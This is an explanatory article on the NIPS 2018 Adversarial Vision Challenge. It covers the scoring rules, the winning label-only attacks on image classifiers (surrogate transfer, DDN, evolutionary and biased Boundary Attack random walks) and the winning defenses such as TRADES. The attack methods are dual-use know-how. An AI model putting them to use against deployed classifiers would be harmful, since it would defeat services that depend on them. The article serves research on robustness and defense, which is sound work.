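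This rule made the contest harder for defenders, because adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. The team that came second in the model track combined three networks mainly to recover some of that accuracy. The rule is sensible, since a classifier that labels every image "bus" is impossible to fool but useless. However, it makes a model's score a combination of accuracy and robustness, so two models with the same score may have quite different strengths.

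### What the distances mean

The organizers' FAQ, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, explains that they scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 before computing the L2 distance. If a change is spread evenly over all 12,288 values, a distance of 1 means that each value changes by 1/√12,288, or 0.009. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this is about 2.3. The table converts some other distances in the same way:

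| L2 distance | Even change per value, out of 255 | Where the distance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.7 | Best untargeted attack on the leaderboard |
| 2.3 | 5.3 | Fifth-best untargeted attack |
| 3.4 | 7.9 | A common L∞ limit in tests on CIFAR-10, used in full on every value |
| 11.2 | 26 | Untargeted guessing with random noise |
| 20.2 | 46 | Plain Boundary Attack, targeted |
| 28 | 64 | Typical distance to a gray image |

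The two leaderboard scores are from AIcrowd. The figures for random noise and the plain Boundary Attack come from *Guessing Smart*, which tested both against the contest's top five models with 1,000 queries per photograph. The noise attack drew random images at a fixed distance from the photograph and reduced the distance whenever one of them fooled the model.

With only 1,000 queries on images of this size, the targeted version of the Boundary Attack made very little progress, a point the laboratory tests had left open. Its median distance was not far below that of a plain gray image, and the starting image was still clearly visible in the published example.

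Real attacks don't spread their changes evenly, so the middle column is only a rough guide to how an image looks. If an attack with a distance of 1.6 changes only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, each value in the patch changes by about 29 out of 255. Brendel and colleagues show the closest adversarial images that the five best untargeted attacks found for three photographs against the three winning defenses. The changes to a lighthouse and a bus are clearly visible but would not mislead a person, and the changes to a parking meter are hard to see.

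### Finding the top five

Both scores require a top five on the other side, and this creates a circular problem. To know which attacks are the best, the organizers needed to know the best models, and the other way round. The direct solution is to run every attack against every model, but Brendel and colleagues calculated what that would cost. With 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, the models would have to answer

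100 × 100 × 200 × 1,000 = 2,000,000,000 queries.

At 40 milliseconds each, this takes 80 million seconds on one graphics processor, or about 925 days.

The organizers ran the competition in elimination rounds. In round 1, every attack ran against every model on only 10 images, and the better half of the models and attacks advanced. In round 2, the remaining attacks ran against the remaining models on 20 images, and again half advanced. This continued until ten models and ten attacks were left. The organizers then ran all ten attacks against all ten models on 200 images to determine the top five in each track.

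Most of the saving comes from using few images while there are many entries. In the example with 100 models and 100 attacks, round 1 takes about 46 days of processor time, round 2 takes 23, and the round with the last ten takes 9. These rounds total about 79 days, not counting the smaller rounds in between, and the organizers give a maximum of 82 for the whole procedure. Their figure seems to leave out the last step, re-scoring all submissions on the 200 validation images against the new top five. By the same arithmetic, this would take up to 93 more days.

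Ten images is a small sample for judging a model. A model that mislabels 40 percent of clean images has about a one in six chance of mislabeling at least six of the ten, which would give it a score of zero for the round. Strong entries were less likely to score zero this way, and they only had to finish in the top half. But the procedure could have eliminated a good model early, and readers can't check from the published results whether it did.

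The organizers ran two of these evaluations during the contest, closing submissions for 72 hours each time, and a final one with 500 new images after the deadline. The original schedule, still posted on AIcrowd, had the top five changing every two weeks, but teams worked against the same five opponents for much longer. The first opponents were the baselines.

### Why a score can change by itself

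A model's score depends on which attacks are in the top five, so it can change even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might score 3.0 against the baseline attacks in July and 1.6 against the leading attacks in October. Scores from early in the contest therefore can't be compared with scores from the end.

Even the order of two models can change. Suppose model P scores 2.0 and model Q scores 1.8 against the current top five attacks. If a new attack that exploits a weakness in P but has no effect on Q enters the top five, P might drop to 1.2 while Q stays at 1.8. Q's score goes up if the attack that was pushed out was the only one that worked well against it.

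The final evaluation mostly avoided the circular problem. The organizers started with all models and all attacks and used elimination rounds to find the top five models and the top five attacks together, so no entry's score depended on an outdated list of opponents. Teams that had tuned their entries to the validation images gained no advantage, because the final images were secret. The final scores still measure only how well each model did against the attacks that people submitted in 2018.

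### What the rules excluded

Several rules made the contest fair and practical to run but kept out defenses that a real service might use.

Models had to be deterministic, which excluded, for example, models that randomly shift or resize each image before labeling it. Such a model may label an image near the decision boundary "tiger cat" on one query and "bus" on the next, and an attack that searches for the boundary can go wrong after a single misleading answer. The rule also simplified the scoring, because an image that fools a deterministic model once will fool it every time.

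Models also had to be stateless, meaning they could not use information about earlier images to label a new one. The organizers wanted to prevent a model from storing the original photograph and giving its label to every altered copy. But the rule also excluded the more ordinary defense of watching for suspicious queries. An attack such as the Boundary Attack sends hundreds of similar images in a row, and a company running an image classifier could notice this and block the account.

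Models also had to classify every valid image. If a model returned an error instead, that image counted as adversarial. This rule excluded defenses that try to detect and reject suspicious images.

The most important limit on attackers was the 1,000 queries each attack could make per photograph. The five best attacks together could make up to 5,000 queries per photograph to each model, but they ran separately and could not share results. An attacker allowed as many queries as the Boundary Attack used in its original laboratory tests might get much closer to the photographs than any program in the contest, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would withstand a longer attack.

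Attackers also had no access to the weights of other teams' models. But teams had to release their code as open source to be eligible for the final scoring, and the organizers planned to make the repositories public after the contest. Researchers could then study the defenses under conditions the contest did not allow.

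## The winning attacks

Four teams took the six podium places in the two attack tracks:

| Place | Untargeted attacks | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU |
| 2 | csy530216 | ttbrunner |
| 3 | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR |

Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS in Montreal entered as JeromeR. Petuum-CMU was a group of six from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University. Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing entered as csy530216, and Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl of fortiss in Munich entered as ttbrunner. Each team described its own method in the results report by Brendel and colleagues.

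All four teams used surrogate models, though to different degrees. JeromeR and Petuum-CMU computed adversarial images on surrogates and used the target's labels to test and improve them. The other two teams ran random walks similar to the Boundary Attack. The team csy530216 started its walk from an image computed on a surrogate, and ttbrunner used a surrogate's gradients to steer its walk.

### Directions from eleven surrogates

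The idea behind JeromeR's attack is that a direction that leads to an adversarial example on one model often leads to one on another model too, but at a different distance. For each photograph x, the program does the following:

1. Compute two adversarial images on each surrogate, one with a method called Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) and one with a single gradient step.
2. Subtract the photograph from each image and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction g.
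3. Send the target the image x + λg with a small λ, and increase λ exponentially until the label changes. Then find the boundary more exactly by repeatedly halving the interval.
4. Keep the closest adversarial image from all the directions.
5. Refine it with the Boundary Attack.

For example, suppose λ starts at 0.1 and doubles each time. The target labels the image "tiger cat" at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and "bus" at 1.6. The boundary lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.6, and five halvings narrow this down to an interval of 0.025. The search has used ten queries. Rony and Hafemann had eleven surrogates and two methods, which gives 22 directions, so at ten queries each the search would use 220 of the 1,000 queries and leave 780 for the Boundary Attack. (The starting value and the number of halvings are invented, and the team did not publish how it divided its queries.)

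The single-step method is a variant of the fast gradient sign method. It moves along the gradient itself instead of using only the signs:

x̃ = x + ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖

Here J is the surrogate's loss. This update suits a contest scored by L2 distance because it makes larger changes to the pixel values that affect the loss most.

The eleven surrogates were versions of ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet, three families of image classifiers. Five were ordinary networks, four had adversarial training with DDN, and two had ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other networks.

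The attack worked very well in the untargeted track, but in the targeted track it often found no adversarial image and returned a training image of the target class instead. This may not have helped, because the gray-image rule for failed attacks applied in this track too, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)*, and two unrelated photographs are usually farther apart than a photograph and a gray image. The assumption that gave a distance of about 28 for the gray image gives about 39 for two unrelated photographs. But the score was a median, so the exact distances for failed attacks didn't matter as long as failures made up less than half of the results.

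### How DDN works

DDN is a white-box attack, so the team could run it only on its surrogates. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues describe it in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. They wanted it to find adversarial examples as close to the original images as those of the Carlini & Wagner attack, but much faster.

The Carlini & Wagner attack is slow because, for each image, it has to search for the right balance between keeping the change small and getting a wrong label. If the weight on the wrong label is too small, the image is not adversarial, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. On MNIST, the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

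DDN has no such weight. It handles the direction of the change δ and its length ε separately. It starts at the photograph with δ = 0 and ε = 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, scale it to length α and add it to δ. (For a targeted attack, use the loss for the target label and subtract.)
2. If the current image is adversarial, reduce ε by 5 percent. Otherwise increase it by 5 percent.
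3. Set the new image to x + ε · δ/‖δ‖, and clip any pixel value that is out of range.

The step length α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01, so the direction changes a lot at first and only slightly later. At the end, DDN returns the closest adversarial image it has found.

Suppose the direction has settled and the boundary in that direction is at distance 0.8. Starting from 1, the length falls to 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.77. At 0.77 the image is no longer adversarial, so the length rises to 0.8125. That image is adversarial, so the length falls to 0.7719 and then rises to 0.8104. Each change is 5 percent, but a decrease followed by an increase multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so DDN moves toward the boundary by a quarter of a percent every two steps.

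Scaling the gradient in step 1 keeps the steps similar in size. The loss often starts close to zero and grows by several orders of magnitude as the image changes, so without scaling, the first steps would be tiny and the later ones huge.

Rony and colleagues tested DDN on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an Inception-v3 network. DDN reached a median L2 distance of 0.32 with 100 iterations, which took about ten minutes. The Carlini & Wagner attack reached 0.40 and took over 35 hours. DeepFool did better than DDN on this network, with a median of 0.27, but it did badly on adversarially trained ones. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, DeepFool's median was 0.96, compared with 0.59 for DDN with 1,000 iterations.

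Speed mattered because the contest's time limit came to 90 seconds per photograph. At full settings, the Carlini & Wagner attack took about 128 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a single network. The contest's photographs were smaller, but JeromeR had to attack eleven networks.

### Why robust surrogates helped

Rony and Hafemann found that adversarially trained surrogates gave better directions than ordinary ones. In their example, which used one photograph and an adversarially trained DenseNet-161 as the target, the direction from an adversarially trained ResNet-101 surrogate reached the target's decision boundary at a much smaller distance than the direction from an ordinary ResNet-101.

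A likely reason is that the best models in the contest were adversarially trained too. *Guessing Smart*, by Brunner, Diehl and others, reports that most of the winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to some small changes, so a direction that exploits this sensitivity in an ordinary network may have little effect on an adversarially trained one. If a direction still works on an adversarially trained surrogate, it probably exploits a weakness that this training does not remove.

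Petuum-CMU reached a similar conclusion, but found that adversarial images transferred best when the surrogate had a good balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on adversarial ones. This suggests that making a surrogate as robust as possible is not the best strategy, because it would lower accuracy on clean images too much.

Neither team published measurements of this effect. JeromeR's single example is weak evidence on its own, but two of the four podium teams, including the winners of both tracks, trained robust surrogates and reported that doing so helped.

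### Three gradient attacks, and the best result

Petuum-CMU's attack was simpler. The team trained its surrogates with TRADES, the form of adversarial training it used for its winning defense. It then ran three gradient attacks on them: PGD, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The program checked which of the resulting images fooled the target and returned the one closest to the original.

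The team used a single ResNet-34 as the surrogate for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, they trained a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 independently and averaged their logits. An image that fools the average is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network. This matters more for targeted attacks, because the surrogate and the target model have to make the same mistake.

The team used several attacks because it expected each defense's weaknesses to vary by image class, so one attack might do better on photographs of buses and another on photographs of cats. Two of the three attacks, PGD and DeepFool, were set to keep the L∞ distance small, although the contest used L2. Choosing the result with the smallest L2 distance partly made up for this, but the changes to the images might have been smaller if all three attacks had minimized L2 directly. DeepFool was also designed for untargeted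 attacks, so PGD and the fast gradient sign method probably produced most of the successful results in the targeted track.

In the published outline, the attack queries the target only to check the three finished images, which uses three of the 1,000 queries. The submitted program may have used more, for example to find the right size for each change, but the outline includes no random walk or search along the boundary. The attack still won the targeted track, where JeromeR's larger collection of surrogates often failed.

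Targeted attacks remained much harder than untargeted ones. Brendel and colleagues show the closest images that the five best targeted attacks found against the three winning defenses. The changes are much larger than in the untargeted track, and some images contain visible features of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

### An evolutionary random walk

The attack by csy530216 placed second in the untargeted track. It starts from an adversarial image computed on a single surrogate, the organizers' adversarially trained ResNet-50 baseline, then improves it with a random walk that uses only the labels the target model returns.

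The main difference from the Boundary Attack is how it generates the random change:

1. Draw 300 random numbers, arranged as a tiny color image of 10 by 10 pixels.
2. Enlarge this image to 40 by 40 pixels by interpolating between neighboring values, which makes the noise smooth.
3. Place it in the middle of an empty image of 64 by 64 pixels.

The program then moves the current adversarial image a fraction μ of the way toward the photograph, adds the noise, and rescales the total change so that the noise does not increase the distance. It uses one query to check the result.

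Cheng and Dong limited the noise to a central square, which covers 39 percent of the pixels, because they assumed that changes to the main object matter most, and the main object is usually near the center of a photograph. They made the noise smooth, citing a finding by Guo and colleagues that smooth noise gives better search directions. Together, these choices reduce the number of dimensions to search from 12,288 to 300, which makes it easier to find a useful direction by chance.

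The attack adjusts the fraction μ as it runs to keep the success rate of its proposals near one in five. It regularly multiplies μ by exp(P − 1/5), where P is the share of recent proposals that succeeded. If 40 percent succeed, μ grows by 22 percent, and the attack moves inward faster. If none succeed, μ shrinks by 18 percent.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, prove that a random walk of this kind needs the inward move. In a space with many dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to the line between the current image and the photograph, so it nearly always increases the distance. If all values vary equally, the probability that plain Gaussian noise brings the image closer is at most

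4d² / (σ²n²)

where d is the current distance, σ the size of the noise per value and n the number of values. With their setting of σ = 0.01d and an image of the contest's size, this is about 1 in 3,800. An attack without the inward move would probably use up all 1,000 queries without a single improvement.

#### Learning from successful steps

The program also learns which of the 300 numbers are worth changing. Each number has its own variance, and together these form a diagonal covariance matrix C. After every successful step with noise z, the program updates a running record p of successful directions, and then the variances:

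p ← 0.99 p + √(0.01 × 1.99) · z/σ

Cᵢᵢ ← 0.999 Cᵢᵢ + 0.001 pᵢ²

If successful steps keep changing one number in the same direction, the record for that number and its variance both grow, so later proposals change it more. A full covariance matrix would also capture how pairs of numbers vary together, but it would have 90,000 entries instead of 300.

This adaptation probably contributed little within the contest's limit of 1,000 queries. If one query in five succeeds, that limit allows about 200 updates, after which the starting variances still have a weight of 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82 percent. In later face recognition tests by Dong and colleagues, adapting the variances reduced the mean squared change by only 4 to 10 percent, even with 10,000 queries.

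The random walk was a clear improvement even without a surrogate. Dong and colleagues compared a later version, the evolutionary attack, with the Boundary Attack on three face recognition networks. In one test, both attacks started from random noise and tried to stop the SphereFace network from matching two photographs of the same person. After 1,000 queries, the mean squared change was 0.0016 for the evolutionary attack and 0.023 for the Boundary Attack, so the evolutionary attack's typical L2 distance was almost four times smaller. Unlike the contest entry, the later version searched a space of 45 by 45 by 3 numbers and changed only a twentieth of them at a time. The networks it attacked had no special defenses.

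The same study found that the attack progressed faster in smaller search spaces. In the smallest, which was 15 by 15 by 3, the final changes to the image were relatively large. A small space was still a sensible choice for an attack limited to 1,000 queries.

### The biased Boundary Attack

Brunner and Diehl came second in the targeted track. They kept the Boundary Attack but made its sideways steps favor directions that are more likely to succeed. The original attack draws these steps evenly from all directions.

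Brunner and Diehl expected smooth changes to work better because several of the best defenses in the 2017 contest removed fine noise from images or transformed them at random. They replaced the Gaussian noise with Perlin noise, a method from computer graphics for generating natural-looking textures such as clouds. Each call to the noise function shuffles a list of 256 numbers and produces a new smooth pattern. Guo and colleagues used low-frequency noise for the same purpose.

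The other is a surrogate's gradient. At each step, the program moves the current image slightly toward the photograph, so that the model no longer gives it the target label, and computes the surrogate's gradient there. It removes the part of the gradient that points toward or away from the photograph, because the sideways step must keep the distance the same. Then it mixes the rest, η_PG, with the random step η, after scaling both to length 1:

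η_biased = (1 − w) · η + w · η_PG

A step with w = 0 is purely random, and a step with w = 1 follows the surrogate's gradient exactly, as PGD would. The contest setting of w = 0.5 has a large effect, though Brunner and Diehl describe it as a slight bias. The random step is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so an equal mixture of the two moves about 71 percent of its length along the gradient, compared with about 0.9 percent for a purely random step.

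A poor surrogate only slows the search down, which is an advantage over an ordinary transfer attack. The random part of the search still explores other directions, and the attack keeps every improvement it confirms by querying the target.

#### Measurements against the top five models

*Guessing Smart* reports the effect of each change against the contest's five best models, with 1,000 queries per photograph:

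| Attack | Track | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, Gaussian noise | Untargeted | 11.15 |
| Random guessing, Perlin noise | Untargeted | 4.28 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 20.2 |
| Boundary Attack, Perlin noise | Targeted | 15.1 |
| Boundary Attack, Perlin noise and surrogate gradients | Targeted | 9.5 |

The random guessing attack is the most surprising result, because it uses no surrogate model and doesn't follow the boundary. Brunner and Diehl had intended it as a dummy submission, but changing the type of noise reduced its median distance by 62 percent, enough for a place in the top ten of the untargeted track. Its distance was still more than two and a half times the winning score of 1.6.

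In the targeted track, Perlin noise reduced the Boundary Attack's distance by 25 percent, and surrogate gradients reduced it by another 37 percent. In one example, the attack started from a picture of a butterfly and moved toward a photograph of a salamander. After 1,000 queries, the original attack had reached a distance of 9.4, while the version with both changes had reached 4.4 and the butterfly was almost invisible.

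The surrogate helped much less in the same researchers' laboratory tests. They ran targeted attacks on an ordinary Inception-v3 network for ImageNet and counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance fell below 25.89. After 15,000 queries, the original Boundary Attack succeeded on 33 percent of the images. Perlin noise raised this to 57 percent, and adding surrogate gradients to 60 percent.

*Guessing Smart* suggests that the choice of surrogate explains the difference. The laboratory tests used one ordinary network, while the contest entry combined the organizers' ResNet-18 baseline with their adversarially trained ResNet-50 baseline. This fits what JeromeR and Petuum-CMU found, but the targets, image sizes and query limits also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a robust surrogate.

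### Removing unnecessary noise

The Tianjin University team that came fourth in both attack tracks also started from surrogate gradients, but put more effort into reducing the change afterward. *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) describes a two-part method that matches the team's short account of its entry.

The "Curls" part follows two paths from the photograph. One increases the surrogate's loss at every step, as usual. The other first reduces the loss, which makes the surrogate more confident of the correct label, and then increases it. A path that only increases the loss can end at a local maximum without crossing the target's boundary. The second path gives the attack another chance to cross it, because it starts increasing the loss from a slightly different place. After each round, the program searches the line between the photograph and the adversarial image for another adversarial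 image that is closer to the photograph.

The "Whey" part removes noise that isn't needed to keep the image adversarial. It groups the changed values by the size of the change and tries to halve the changes in each group, starting with the largest changes. Then it repeatedly picks about 1 percent of the values at random and resets them to their originals in the photograph. After each attempt, it queries the target and undoes the step if the image is no longer adversarial.

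Shi and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributed on Tiny ImageNet, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. The Curls paths alone gave a median distance of 1.31. Adding the line search reduced it to 1.11, halving the groups reduced it to 0.94, and the random resets reduced it to 0.84. The whole attack used about 200 queries per image, including up to 80 to remove noise.

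The published version could not have run in the contest unchanged, because it uses the target's loss to decide when to switch from downhill to uphill. But the line search and noise removal need only labels, and they account for all of the improvement from 1.31 to 0.84.

### Transfer and the organizers' aim

The organizers wanted to encourage attacks that rely only on a model's final decision. Brendel and colleagues argued that such attacks are much harder to defend against than transfer attacks, which ensemble adversarial training could already stop effectively. The winning entries followed the rules, as none had access to the target's scores or gradients. But both first-place attacks relied mainly on transfer from surrogates, and both random-walk attacks in the top three also used a surrogate. *Guessing Smart* describes most of the winning attacks as variants of PGD transfer attacks with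 large collections of adversarially trained surrogates.

Transfer attacks did better against the leading models than anything else in the contest, even though most of those models used some form of ensemble adversarial training. This is evidence against the organizers' view of transfer attacks. The difference was that attackers now trained their surrogate models to be robust too.

The contest's conditions also favored transfer. Every team knew the target's classes and had its training images and the three baselines. Someone attacking a company's private classifier may lack all of this and would have to use a surrogate less similar to the target. The query limit favored transfer too, because an attacker can use a good surrogate to choose a direction before the first query.

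Label-only search still contributed a good deal. JeromeR finished with the Boundary Attack, although the team did not publish how much this improved its results. The entry by csy530216 used one public baseline to find a starting point and came second to a team with eleven surrogates. ttbrunner also used only public baselines and finished ahead of JeromeR in the targeted track. In both cases, a better random walk seems to have made up for weaker surrogates. As Brendel and colleagues say, the winners used their queries far more efficiently than the baseline attacks, but some of that gain came from better surrogates rather than better use of the labels.

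In the ImageNet tests in *Guessing Smart*, whether a transfer attack or the Boundary Attack did better depended on the number of queries. After 1,000 queries, a PGD transfer attack with an ordinary surrogate had succeeded on 8 percent of the images, and the original Boundary Attack, which uses no surrogate, on 3 percent. After 15,000 queries, the transfer attack had reached 9 percent and the Boundary Attack 33 percent.

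## The winning defenses

The three models that held out best against these attacks all came from adversarial training. The teams differed in how they made the adversarial examples to train on, and in how many networks they put into the final model:

| Place | Team | Training examples | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | Images that change the network's own output as much as possible | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 |
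| 2 | Wilson | PGD images, plus images transferred from other networks | Two ResNet-18s and an Inception-V4 |
| 3 | JeromeR | The closest adversarial images that DDN could find | One ResNeXt-50 |

The Wilson team consisted of Xuefei Ning, Wenshuo Li and Yu Wang from Tsinghua University. The results report by Brendel and colleagues includes the teams' own accounts of their models.

### Natural error and boundary error

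Petuum-CMU's method, TRADES, starts by splitting a classifier's errors into two kinds. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 20 wrong without any attack. It gets another 30 right, but for each of these there is an image within distance ε that it labels differently. Its natural error is 20 percent and its boundary error is 30 percent. The robust error is the share of photographs that the classifier mislabels when an attacker may change each one by up to ε, and it is the sum of the two:

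R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f)

The robust error is never smaller than the natural error, because an attacker doesn't need to change a photograph that the classifier already mislabels. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* gives this inequality correctly, but the results report reverses it as R_rob ≤ R_nat, which would mean that attacks make a classifier more accurate.

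The team uses an example to show that low natural error and low robust error can conflict. It divides a line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, alternately labeled "tiger cat" and "bus". A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100 percent because every point is within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that labels every point "bus" is wrong half the time, and no attack can change its output, so both its errors are 50 percent.

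### The TRADES loss

A training program can't minimize these errors directly. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors the same, so there is no gradient to follow. TRADES replaces both errors with a smooth loss L:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the photograph x, y is the true label, and B(x, ε) is the ball of all images within distance ε of x. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which rewards accuracy on clean photographs. The second term penalizes any change in output within the ball. This penalty has weight 1/λ, so a small λ favors robustness.

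For L the team used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph of a tiger cat 90 percent "tiger cat" and 10 percent "bus". The first term, which measures accuracy, is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The second term, before weighting, is 0.325 if no image in the ball changes the output, and 0.551 if the worst one lowers "tiger cat" to 60 percent. With 1/λ = 6, a value the team used on CIFAR-10, that difference adds 1.36 to the total loss, about 13 times the accuracy term. The top label is still correct at 60 percent, so the penalty applies well before an attack succeeds.

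The loss in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has a single term, which compares the output for the adversarial image with the true label, so the defender has no direct way to trade accuracy against robustness. Like TRADES, adversarial logit pairing, the method behind one of the baselines, compares the outputs for the original and adversarial images, but it uses the L2 distance between logits. It also uses the adversarial image that most increases the loss on the true label, while TRADES uses the one that changes the output most. Because the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't involve the true label, a defender can compute it for unlabeled images.

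On the page for their code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend setting the weight between 1 and 10, and note that larger values make a model more robust but less accurate. In their CIFAR-10 tests, raising it from 0.1 to 5 nearly doubled accuracy under PGD but reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 91 to 82 percent. The same change reduced clean accuracy on MNIST by only a quarter of a percentage point, probably because handwritten digits are easier to classify.

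### What the theory covers

For two classes, the team proved that its loss keeps the robust error in check. Let the true label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier's label be the sign of a single number f(x). The product f(x)·f(x′) is then negative when x and x′ have different labels. One loss that fits the proof is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), which is above 1 for every negative a. It therefore adds at least 1 for each photograph whose label an attacker can flip, and its average can't be smaller than the boundary error. With the hinge loss, the result is

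R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ + E[ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ]

where R_φ(f) is the average hinge loss on clean data, and a star marks the lowest value that any classifier can reach. The team also proved that no tighter bound holds for every classifier and every distribution of data. In a test with handwritten 1s and 3s, the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007.

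This explains why the loss has two terms, but it doesn't guarantee that the contest model was robust. The contest had 200 classes, and the team describes its extension to more than two classes as a heuristic. The bound also requires the true maximum over the ball. PGD only approximates this maximum, so the computed loss can be too low.

### The training loop and the ensemble

TRADES repeats four steps until training ends:

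1. Take a batch of training photographs.
2. Add very faint random noise to each photograph x to get a starting image x′. Without the noise the search could not begin, because at x′ = x the two outputs are identical and the gradient of the second term is zero.
3. Take K steps of PGD, each of which makes the output for x′ less like the output for x:

   x′ ← Π( x′ + η₁ · sign(∇ₓ′ L(f(x), f(x′))) )

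4. Add up both terms of the loss for the whole batch, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The results report has a second misprint in step 3, where the first x′ is wrongly placed inside the sign function. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* is the better source for programming the method.

On CIFAR-10 the team used K = 10, so each weight update required ten extra gradient computations. The team says adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. For the contest, the team trained on 550,000 images, including altered copies of the Tiny ImageNet photographs. The results report does not give the winning entry's values of ε, K or λ.

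Petuum-CMU trained three networks separately in this way and added up their logits, with a weight of 0.25 for ResNet-18, 0.25 for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for ResNet-152. The class with the highest total was the model's answer. Here is an invented example with two classes:

| Network | Weight | "Tiger cat" | "Bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
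| Weighted sum | | 4.75 | 3.85 |

Two of the three networks rank "bus" first, but the model outputs "tiger cat" because the largest network gives that label a high probability and has as much weight as the other two combined. Exploiting a quirk of ResNet-18 alone is therefore often not enough to fool the model. But the three networks are similar and were trained on the same photographs by the same method, so they probably share many weaknesses.

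### Wilson's transferred examples

Wilson trained on two kinds of adversarial examples at once. The team made the first kind, white-box examples, by running PGD from a random starting point on the network being trained. PGD could change each value by at most 4, in steps of 1. If these numbers use the usual scale from 0 to 255, changing every value by the full 4 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, close to the 1.6 that the best untargeted attack reached.

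The second kind came from other networks, as in ensemble adversarial training, which earlier researchers had done with attacks of one or two steps. Wilson used a longer attack and stopped it early:

1. Train a defended network on white-box examples only.
2. Train two ordinary networks, a VGG11 and an Inception-V4, and add the organizers' ResNet-18 baseline as a third.
3. For each training photograph, follow the gradient of one of these three networks step by step, and check after each step whether the defended network from step 1 still gives the right label.
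4. Stop as soon as it doesn't, and save the image.
5. Mix the saved images with fresh white-box examples in every training batch.

Early stopping adapts the strength of the attack to each photograph. If the defended network mislabels a tiger cat after two steps, the program saves an image with a small change, while a bus that takes nine steps gets a larger one. The team found early stopping important, as its extensive attempts to train on transferred examples without it did not improve the model.

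The choice of source networks may have helped too, since ttbrunner's attack used the same ResNet-18 baseline as a surrogate. Training on adversarial images from that baseline probably prepared the model better for attacks that relied on it. Wilson published no test of this.

#### Mutual adversarial training

Wilson's other new technique has several networks learn from each other. It extends an earlier method called mutual learning, in which networks train side by side and each tries to match the others' outputs. In Wilson's version, one network i receives an adversarial image while the others receive the clean one. The loss for network i then includes the term

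KL( mean of p₋ᵢ(x) ‖ pᵢ(x_adv) )

where p₋ᵢ(x) are the other networks' probabilities for the clean photograph and pᵢ(x_adv) are network i's probabilities for the adversarial image. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are equal. If the other networks give "tiger cat" 90 percent on average and network i gives it 60 percent, with "bus" as the only other class, the divergence is 0.226. The networks take turns in the role of network i within every batch.

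This penalty resembles the second term in TRADES. Both push a network's output for the adversarial image toward an output for the clean photograph. TRADES takes the clean output from the same network, while Wilson's method takes it from the other networks.

The team reports promising results against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 but only a marginal improvement on Tiny ImageNet, the contest's dataset. It used the technique anyway for two of the three networks in its final model, a ResNet-18 and an Inception-V4. The other ResNet-18 had normal adversarial training.

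The team reported that larger batches also helped. It trained on a single GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for gaming computers, with batches of 50 images for each of at most four types of adversarial example. A team with more hardware could probably have got better results with the same method.

### Training on the closest adversarial example

JeromeR trained on images from its own DDN attack, which searches for the adversarial image closest to a photograph. The loss is the usual one, computed on the adversarial image x̃ with the true label:

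J̃(x, y, θ) = J(x̃, y, θ)

If the closest image that DDN finds is more than ε = 2.0 from the photograph, the program shortens the change δ to that length:

δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖

The method of Mądry and colleagues looks for the image with the highest loss anywhere in the permitted neighborhood. Suppose the limit is 2.0 and the decision boundary is 0.6 away from a photograph of a tiger cat. The image with the highest loss is probably near the edge of the neighborhood, deep inside the "bus" region, while DDN's image lies just past 0.6. After some training the boundary may have moved to 0.9, and DDN's next image then lies just past 0.9. Once the boundary is more than 2.0 away, DDN's perturbation is shortened to 2.0 and the resulting image no longer fools the network. Further training only increases the network's confidence in the correct label there.

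Rony and colleagues say the aim is to push the boundary away from the photograph at each iteration. They acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of the approach by Mądry and colleagues. But those guarantees assume that the attack finds the true worst case, which PGD only approximates, so Rony and colleagues argue that the fair way to compare the two methods is by experiment.

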